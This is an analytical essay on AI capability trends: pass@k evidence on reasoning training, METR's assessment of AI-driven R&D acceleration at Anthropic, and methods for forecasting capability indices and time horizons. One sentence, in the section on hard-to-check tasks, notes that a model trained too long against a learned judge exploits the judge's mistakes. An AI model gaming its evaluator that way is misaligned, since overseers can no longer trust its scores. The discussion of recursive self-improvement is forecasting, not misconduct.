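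Later models have reached the same scores with far fewer tokens. In its reply to Ord, Epoch compares two models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2, at a low setting, used about 5 million in December. The newer model was more expensive per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. But longer answers can't explain all the progress in 2025, because the number of tokens needed for the same score fell by almost 90 per cent.

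### New ability or likelier answers?

RLHF mostly drew out abilities that models already had, and some researchers think the same is true of reasoning training. The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

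1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two test problems 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained one still solves only the first, so pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

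Yue and colleagues found this crossover in almost every test. They tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual problems. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems than the trained version with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

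A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's successful attempts at the hardest problems to check for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, it had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because an answer has to pass a set of tests. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, though this check used only two problems.

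The trained models fall behind the originals when given many attempts, partly because their answers become less varied. Raising the randomness of their output to match the originals' helped a little, but they still scored lower. By contrast, a small Qwen model distilled from R1, meaning trained on its outputs, beat its original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned new methods. A model can apparently gain more from a better model's solutions than from reinforcement on its own solutions.

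DeepSeek-AI's explanation of R1 is compatible with much of this. The company says in its report that the pretrained model had seen a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then found and strengthened.

But the study covers small models with fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't settle this, as it has no pass@k curve for the pretrained model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view to Yue and colleagues. Unlike training on a fixed set of problems, a curriculum orders problems by difficulty, which might help because a model can't learn from a hard problem it always fails. If it first learns to solve slightly easier ones, it may start to succeed occasionally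 on the hard one too.

Epoch AI also disagrees with the strong version of the claim. It replied to Ord that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, and gave many of METR's tasks as examples.

For long tasks, the distinction between new ability and likelier answers becomes less clear. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95 per cent per step, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. One could say that the model could already produce the solution, but it did so too rarely for anyone to find it by sampling. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would contain the answer, which is why they stop at around a thousand. A model's "ability" therefore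 depends on how many attempts the researchers choose to allow.

Reasoning training can still explain the rise in scores even if it adds no new abilities. Benchmarks rarely give a model hundreds of attempts and credit it if any is correct, so training that makes correct answers more likely raises scores. The dispute matters more for how long the gains can continue. If reinforcement learning can only bring pass@1 closer to what the pretrained model achieves in many attempts, its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps improving. That limit was still far away in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the original model's pass@256.

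### How far the gains reach

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted that it would mainly produce models with superhuman skill at a narrow class of problems, those whose answers are easy to check. Such problems make up most of what the usual indices measure. The three series in which Epoch AI found an acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

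The fourth series, built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it has little data from before reasoning models. WeirdML is a programming test with automatic scoring, so the difficulty of checking answers can't be the reason. Epoch suggests that models have had little training for the test's unusually restrictive conditions. If so, reasoning training may help mainly on tasks that resemble the ones developers train on, rather than on all tasks with checkable answers.

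The DeepSeek pair shows a similar limit. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, but DeepSeek-AI reported no great improvement on software engineering tasks, where it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning because each attempt takes so long to test. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) likewise found that R1 was only marginally better than V3, and about level with GPT-4o, on a set of machine-learning research problems.

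Epoch's study of matched pairs is more encouraging. It covered every benchmark in Epoch's collection with scores for both types of model. Reasoning improved scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of them, and only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. The exceptions include GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Whether answers can be checked doesn't explain all the results. On AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

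OpenAI asked human judges to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The judges strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

In July 2025, METR looked beyond software with nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons on these grew at broadly the same rate as in its original study, doubling about every seven months. This is good evidence that progress wasn't confined to software, but weaker evidence about the speed-up, because a similar average rate doesn't show that the rate changed in 2024, and many of these tasks also have answers a computer can check.

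Developers have been trying to get past this limit. OpenAI worked on general methods for hard-to-check tasks as part of its 2025 attempt at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are written proofs. Training on such tasks is difficult because someone or something has to judge the answers, and a model trained for too long against a learned judge starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

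In late 2026, the best models were still weak at some of this work, including METR's open-ended tasks and the tasks that Epoch's staff took from their own jobs. We can't tell from these results whether progress on such work sped up in 2024, because nobody gave the same tasks to GPT-4 or o1 when those models were new. Testing the older models now is getting harder, as OpenAI has already withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its developer service.

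## Judging whether a second speed-up began in late 2025

Researchers have had two years to study the speed-up of 2024 and still disagree about its cause. A possible second speed-up, starting around October 2025, is harder to judge because few models have come out since then and Anthropic, whose models show the clearest signs of it, keeps much of its data secret.

### One model and two very different slopes

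The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes its internal benchmarks, so AECI scores don't belong in the same series as Epoch AI's. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on AECI, and Mythos Preview was well above it.

In its report on the model, Anthropic fitted two joined lines to the scores and tried two dates for the break.

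| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, because many models determine it. The later slope more than doubles, from 28.8 to 67.4 points a year, mainly because the line makes a similar rise in less time. At the lower slope, it climbs 10.6 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. At the higher slope, it climbs 11.3 points in the 61 days from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

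Because the period after the break is so short, small errors change the slope a lot. If Mythos Preview's score was 3 points too high, the error adds 18 points a year to a slope measured over 61 days, and up to 8 to one measured over 134 days. The announcement date matters just as much, even though a company's choice of date isn't evidence of how fast its models are improving. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the 61-day slope would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67.4. If it had announced the model a month earlier, the slope would have been about 133.

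Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which fit the old trend. The Opus models alone showed no break from that trend.

In April, the sensible reading was that one model had scored about 5 points more than expected. Readers estimated from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That was a gain of 8 points in two months, when the old trend would have added 2.6. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

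### What METR found at Anthropic

More evidence came seven months later, on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that donations fund METR and that Anthropic invited the evaluators.

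METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
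| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analyst's choices, and 1.1 is close to no speed-up. I would give this range more weight than the interval, since nobody knows which choices are right.

The baseline starts after the flat year of 2023 and includes Anthropic's first reasoning model, so a slow early period can't have produced the doubling. At 1.9 times 15.5, AECI would be rising about 29 points a year. That is almost exactly the rate in one of Anthropic's two April fits, which placed the break at Opus 4.5, while the slope of 67.4 in the other fit didn't last.

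METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the Anthropic-only estimate presumably reflects Anthropic's own progress better.

METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving rival developers confidential details that might speed them up. METR was free to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also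 says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

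The factor of 2 matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risks were low. But estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so they can't show whether the true figure is above 2.

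### Could one larger model explain it?

Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. A larger model would raise the score once without changing the slope, much as a fixed amount of reasoning training would. That fits well with the return to trend with Opus 4.7.

A one-time gain from Mythos Preview fits the rest of the year less well. If Anthropic had kept its old pace of 15.5 points a year and gained an extra 5.4 points from Mythos Preview, it would have gained 20.9 points between October 2025 and October 2026, or 1.35 times the old rate. This is below METR's interval but well inside the range from other analyses.

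Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point from METR's chart in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The results for public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace, but Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The trend could include both a sudden jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways, with an AI model's help, and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and training the next one takes months. This gave a slope 1.69 times the old one. On this reading,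 progress ran at about one and a half times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

Fitted on their own, the recent Opus models rise 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line above them. At these rates the two lines would soon cross, so at least one rate has to change. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was training its Opus models on the outputs of the larger models, which lets a smaller model improve quickly, but only until it catches up.

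### Did each lab speed up only once?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation. Each lab may have sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The industry's apparent second speed-up could then be reasoning training reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores make a test possible because they show when each developer released its first strong reasoning model and how much higher that model scored than the developer's best model without reasoning training.

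| Developer | Best model without reasoning training | First strong reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), 135.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), 144.6 | 8.8 |

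All three companies made jumps of similar size within seven months. Anthropic's came in February 2025, nine months before Opus 4.5, so the simplest version of the explanation has the wrong date.

A developer can adopt reasoning training early but scale it up late, which may explain why Anthropic's progress sped up when it did. In the seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best score rose only 5.1 points, or 8.6 a year. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 15.6 points, or 22 a year. OpenAI had greatly increased its reinforcement learning between o1 and GPT-5, and Anthropic may have done the same some months later. Only Anthropic's compute records could confirm this.

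The other half of the claim, that OpenAI did not speed up again, depends on which models one counts. The next table shows pairs of lines fitted to Epoch's scores, with the point where they join fixed at 1 October 2025 to match METR's date. Each row uses only models that set a record within the named group.

| Group | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers, from o1-mini | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.35 |
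| Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.40 |
| Anthropic, without Claude Fable 5 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI, from o1-mini | 12.5 | 17.2 | 1.38 |
| OpenAI, without Pro versions | 13.5 | 11.2 | 0.83 |

OpenAI seems to have sped up as much as Anthropic only if one counts its Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer. Without them, its pace fell slightly. Including them raises the end of OpenAI's series more than the beginning, because Epoch has no score for a Pro version of o1 and Pro versions after GPT-5 Pro had a much larger advantage over the ordinary ones. The ordinary versions are the fairer comparison, and from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 their record scores stay within a point of a straight line that rises 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 2 points above that line, which is too little to establish a change.

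Google's released models improved more slowly after Gemini 3 Pro. They gained 8.4 points in the eight months from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and 4.1 in the next nine months. But between February, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and September, Google released only smaller Flash models, so its public scores probably understate what it could do.

Anthropic's gain on OpenAI can be measured in weeks, so it doesn't depend on how the index spaces its scores. In September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched a score that OpenAI's o3 had reached 24 weeks earlier. Opus 4.5 was 16 weeks behind in November, Opus 4.6 was eight weeks behind in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was ahead in June. Some of this gain was recovery from a slow spell, since the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been only ten weeks behind.

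The per-lab scores therefore support a speed-up at Anthropic but give little support to one at OpenAI or Google before September 2026. Across the industry, the evidence for a bend in late 2025 is weak. With the date fixed in advance, BIC gives a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of a bend, but if the date is treated as chosen from the data, the evidence slightly favours no bend. Anthropic's own records give a factor of about 3, and Claude Fable 5 alone accounts for half of the estimated speed-up.

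### Compute, hiring, tuning and unreleased models

Faster growth in compute is an obvious possible explanation for the speed-up, because developers had more money for chips. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Meta's Llama models gained 8 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have needed nearly five times the pretraining compute expected from the trend to gain its extra 5.4 points.

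Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers, who had access to the compute data, were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this may apply only to the change of slope. If Mythos Preview was on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it, compute would still explain why Mythos Preview was so much better.

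How a developer divides its compute can also affect the pace of progress. The commenter popst argues that labs are scaling up methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low baselines, which would produce a temporary acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January data, likewise predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Such an acceleration doesn't require total compute to grow faster, so METR's finding doesn't rule it out.

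Hiring may have helped too. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But steady staff growth was already part of the old trend, so hiring can explain a speed-up only if it accelerated or Anthropic began hiring better people.

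Tuning to benchmarks could raise AECI without an equal rise in ability, because AECI includes tests that Anthropic runs on its own models during development. Anthropic's speed-up is smaller on Epoch's index (1.4) than on AECI (1.9). This difference is at most suggestive of tuning, because the two figures cover different models and METR thinks Anthropic may tune less than other developers. Epoch's series ends with Claude Fable 5 in June and includes no unreleased models.

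Counting unreleased models can create a false speed-up if they are dated by completion and older models by release. Suppose a company improves at a steady 15.5 points a year and finishes each model three months before releasing it. Dating only the newest models by completion places them three months earlier, where they appear 3.9 points above the old trend. Over a single year, this raises the apparent pace from 15.5 to 19.4 points, a factor of 1.25. Giving every model the same kind of date removes this error, but dating them all by release would hide a real speed-up if the company has also begun to hold models back for longer. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate, which suggests that the problem is small for those two.

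The scores are noisy, and dprkay acknowledges that the true scores might lie on a single straight line or a smooth curve, and that the apparent break might merely match what people already expected.

### How much could AI help its own developers?

AI-assisted research probably didn't start the speed-up in late 2025, but it may be what keeps it going. popst doubts that AI sped up any researcher at a lab before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. That is about 18 months too late to have caused the speed-up of 2024, and rather late to have started another in October 2025, because better research takes months to turn into a better model. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure refers to a year later. Anthropic had said in April, after interviewing the people involved, that the gains it could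 identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the effect of AI help would have to be to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. If better methods normally supply half of the progress and compute growth stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If methods supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

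Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement in methods grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The same formula shows what different estimates of researchers' speed-up would mean for overall progress, before any allowance for harder ideas:

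| Estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers | Labour | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to a METR survey, on the value of their work in March 2026 | 2× | 1.2–1.3× |
| METR's inference from Anthropic's code output | 2.8× | 1.3–1.5× |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Anthropic staff on later internal models | 12× | 2.2–2.6× |

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra progress in METR's figure of 1.9, AI alone has to raise overall progress to 1.72. That requires a labour speed-up of roughly four to six times, which is well within the range of the estimates.

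The estimates are weak. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are that large. The figure of 2.8 comes from a METR (2026) note on Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

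Anthropic's fourfold figure came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic cautioned against relying on quick answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post considers this very unlikely. The later twelvefold figure also comes from informal reports by staff.

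The most important disagreement is over how large a speed-up in labour would double the pace of overall progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly a 40-fold speed-up, about ten times what its staff reported. Cotra's assumptions put it at about 10-fold. If Anthropic's estimate was right, even a real twelvefold speed-up would fall well short of doubling progress, and other causes must explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Nobody has published an experiment that would show which estimate is closer.

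OpenAI's scores are a reason to prefer the more cautious estimates. In July 2026 its best ordinary model was within 2 points of Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's index, so its researchers probably had similar help to Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI's ordinary models had not started improving faster. This is weak evidence, because any effect of that help would take months to show in a released model.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

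On the evidence up to December 2026, Anthropic's models probably began improving faster, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. A larger model and other improvements made by people probably started the speed-up, with AI help contributing more as 2026 went on. A lasting speed-up across the industry is much less certain. The explanations imply different scores for 2027, so those results should help to distinguish between them.

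| Explanation | Anthropic in 2027 | Other developers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model | AECI returns to about 15 or 16 points a year | A single jump each, when they train a model of that size |
| Reasoning training scaled up late | Fast until reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute, then slower | No new speed-up |
| Faster growth in compute | Pace rises and falls with compute | The same, each with its own compute |
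| Tuning to benchmarks | AECI keeps rising faster than independent indices; new tests show smaller gains | Depends on how much each one tunes |
| Unreleased models dated earlier | The speed-up shrinks once every model has the same kind of date | No speed-up in either public or internal scores |
| AI-assisted research | AECI rises at 29 points a year or faster, without faster growth in compute | Similar speed-ups wherever researchers have equally good models |
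| Noise | Scores drift back towards the old line | No change |

Epoch's index may provide the most useful of these tests, because it covers all the leading developers. If OpenAI and Google start improving faster on it in 2027 while their compute grows at the usual rate, AI-assisted research becomes by far the best explanation. If Anthropic keeps improving quickly while the other two improve at a steady rate, the cause is more likely to be specific to Anthropic.

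## Forecasting from a trend that has changed slope before

Scores from 2027 will help distinguish between these explanations, but anyone who needs a forecast sooner has three options. One is to extend the most recent trend, which assumes that whatever drives progress now will keep driving it. Another is to extend the trend across the whole series, which assumes that fast and slow periods will average out as they have before. The third is to estimate how much each cause contributes, guess how long each can last, and add up the contributions.

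### Three ways to forecast one date

The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models in September continues the trend at its latest slope, 14.2 points a year. It reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The newest record in the fit is Claude Fable 5's, from 9 June, almost six months before the forecast date.

A single line fitted to all 18 records in the same edition, from GPT-4 onwards, rises 13.6 points a year and gives a forecast of 167.7. This is only a point lower because 13 of the 18 records belong to reasoning models.

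The choice between a single line and two joined lines mattered far more a year earlier. In the December 2025 edition, the single line from Gopher onwards gives 162.2 for 3 December 2026, and the later of the two joined lines gives 170.4. The frontier passed 162 in June 2026, about half a year before that date.

We can forecast yearly improvement by adding up the contributions of its causes, using the rough rates from earlier sections. Tenfold more pretraining compute adds about 8 points, so fourfold growth a year adds 4.8. If developers also need only a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same score, that adds another 4.8. Tenfold more reinforcement learning compute adds about 2.7 points. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of all compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, or fourfold a year, which adds 1.6 points. The sum is 11.3 points a year, compared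 with 17.7 if reinforcement learning compute could still grow a thousandfold each year.

| What the forecaster extends | Points a year | 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest regime (reasoning models) | 14.2 | 168.8 |
| Whole series since GPT-4 | 13.6 | 167.7 |
| Causes, with reinforcement learning growing only as fast as total compute | 11.3 | 167.4 |
| Causes, with reinforcement learning growing a thousandfold a year | 17.7 | 170.5 |
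| Latest regime at twice the pace, through AI-assisted research | 28.4 | 175.7 |

The last three rows start from the value of Epoch's line on 9 June.

The newest published record is Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, which is 5 points above Epoch's line and just inside the interval for 3 December. But the score comes from a later edition than the one used for the line, and if it has drifted as much as GPT-6 Astra's score did, the comparable figure is about 171. That is within 5 points of every forecast in the table, and the scores have intervals about 6 points wide, so six months is too short to tell the methods apart.

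Having more parts does not make the forecast from causes more precise. The yearly gain in efficiency could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, which would add between 2.4 and 8 points a year. This uncertainty alone is nearly as large as the gap between the slowest and the fastest of the first four rows. The advantage of forecasting from causes is that it gives a reason to expect a change of slope before it shows in the scores.

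It can also describe causes that reinforce themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, models AI-assisted research as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort and so produces better models. A shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much the extra labour raises research effort. Davidson takes the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic as evidence that compute is not yet a strong bottleneck, but thinks it could become one.

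Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger than before. That seems right for a lasting speed-up, but it wouldn't follow from a one-time gain, such as one from a single larger model, and a one-time gain could still explain much of the data.

Mowshowitz goes further and extrapolates the acceleration itself. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors, less than a year away. Such a forecast depends on how fast the slope is changing, but estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so any figure for its rate of change is close to a guess.

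### Time horizons after one year and two

On the ECI, a mistaken slope costs a few points a year. On the time horizon the error multiplies. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

On the January 2026 suite, METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 89 days for models since 2024. The doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 196 days if it starts in 2019. The next table applies all three doubling times to Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 5.3 hours in November 2025.

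| Doubling time | Models since | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 19 hours | 71 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 92 hours | 1,571 hours |

The highest forecast is five times the lowest after one year and 22 times the lowest after two. At two years, the forecasts range from under two working weeks to about nine months of full-time work.

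The ECI gives a rough way to choose between the three trends. At Epoch AI's original ratio of 5 points per doubling, a rise of 14.2 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 129 days, which is close to the middle row. At the 4 points per doubling that the newer suite implies, it would mean one every 103 days. Either way, the 196-day trend looks too slow for the current pace. Epoch's interval for 3 December is nearly 10 points wide, which at 5 points per doubling is about two doublings, or a fourfold range in hours.

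Even the latest rate of improvement isn't fixed. In late 2025 a forum commenter estimated that the horizon had doubled every four months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, but only every seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Extending the slower trend would have given a forecast of about three and a half hours by early February 2026, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours. The change of task suite probably explains some of the gap, but it raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55 per cent.

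Hours may stop being a good measure of models' ability after two more years of doubling. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a project of several months usually divides into pieces of a week or two. If models could reliably do two-week tasks, one copy might plan the project and others carry out the pieces, so the horizon in solo working hours could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Someone would still have to divide the project well, which may itself take months. A forecast of 1,571 hours may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can do.

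### What the prediction interval leaves out

All 500 refits behind Epoch's interval are straight lines. The interval therefore accounts for noisy scores, uncertainty about the slope and variation from one good model to the next, but not for a change of pace after June 2026.

This shows in its width, which grows from 8.0 points on 9 June to 9.8 on 3 December. (It also reaches further above the line than below it, probably because the index is fixed at 130 and 150 and each refit stretches or shrinks everything beyond those values.) Someone who thought a plateau could begin at any time would widen the lower side much faster.

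A forecast can also include the chance of another break in the trend, estimated from past breaks, though the record is short. From March 2022 to June 2026 the frontier clearly changed slope twice, when it flattened after GPT-4 and when it began to rise again in early 2024. The jump at o1 makes three breaks if jumps count, and a speed-up in late 2025 would make four. The 2024 accelerations that Epoch AI found on the ECI and on METR's horizons count as one break, because largely the same developments lie behind both.

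Three breaks in four and a quarter years is a rate of 0.7 a year. If breaks are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one within T years is

1 − e^(−0.7T)

which gives 30 per cent for six months, 50 per cent for a year and 75 per cent for two. With two breaks or four in place of three, the chance for one year would be 38 or 61 per cent. These figures lean on breaks that analysts found by searching the data, and short series produce false ones, so the lower end may be nearer the truth.

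A change of slope makes little difference to a six-month forecast. If the frontier had stopped rising halfway between June and December 2026, it would have ended 3.4 points lower, which is still within the forecast's interval.

Over a year, allowing for a change of slope makes a large difference. Epoch's line reaches 183.0 on 3 December 2027. If the limits keep spreading at their late-2026 rate, the interval for that day will run from about 178 to 192. Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance of a break on a random day during the year, and that a break is equally likely to stop the rise or double it. A break in early January would lower or raise the December value by 13 points, and one in early November by about 1. Combining the cases with and without a break gives a 90 per cent interval of roughly 171 to 196. The central forecast is unchanged, but the range is almost twice as wide, and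 its lower end is barely above the line's value for December 2026.

The forecast depends as much on the slopes assumed after a break as on the chance of a break. Stopping and doubling are both extreme assumptions, though progress almost stopped during the 2023 plateau and was many times faster afterward. Milder breaks would give a narrower range. A forecaster should write these assumptions down, because they now determine most of the forecast.

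### How earlier forecasts did

Reports in November 2024 that pretraining had stopped yielding gains led many people to expect a general plateau. The record score was 136.6 then and 153.1 a year later, so a flat forecast would have been more than 16 points too low. Many of the forecasters were right that OpenAI's big new model had disappointed the company, but they wrongly treated one developer's trouble with one method as a limit on the whole frontier. Two months earlier, o1-preview had shown another way to improve models.

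More careful forecasters expected the gains from reinforcement learning to slow once it took up a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) estimated that compute for reasoning training could keep growing very fast for a year or so, after which its growth would have to fall to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. Later in 2025, Ord thought that the increases that took little compute were nearly used up. A forum post on METR's January 2026 data predicted that the horizon's doubling time would lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months by 2027.

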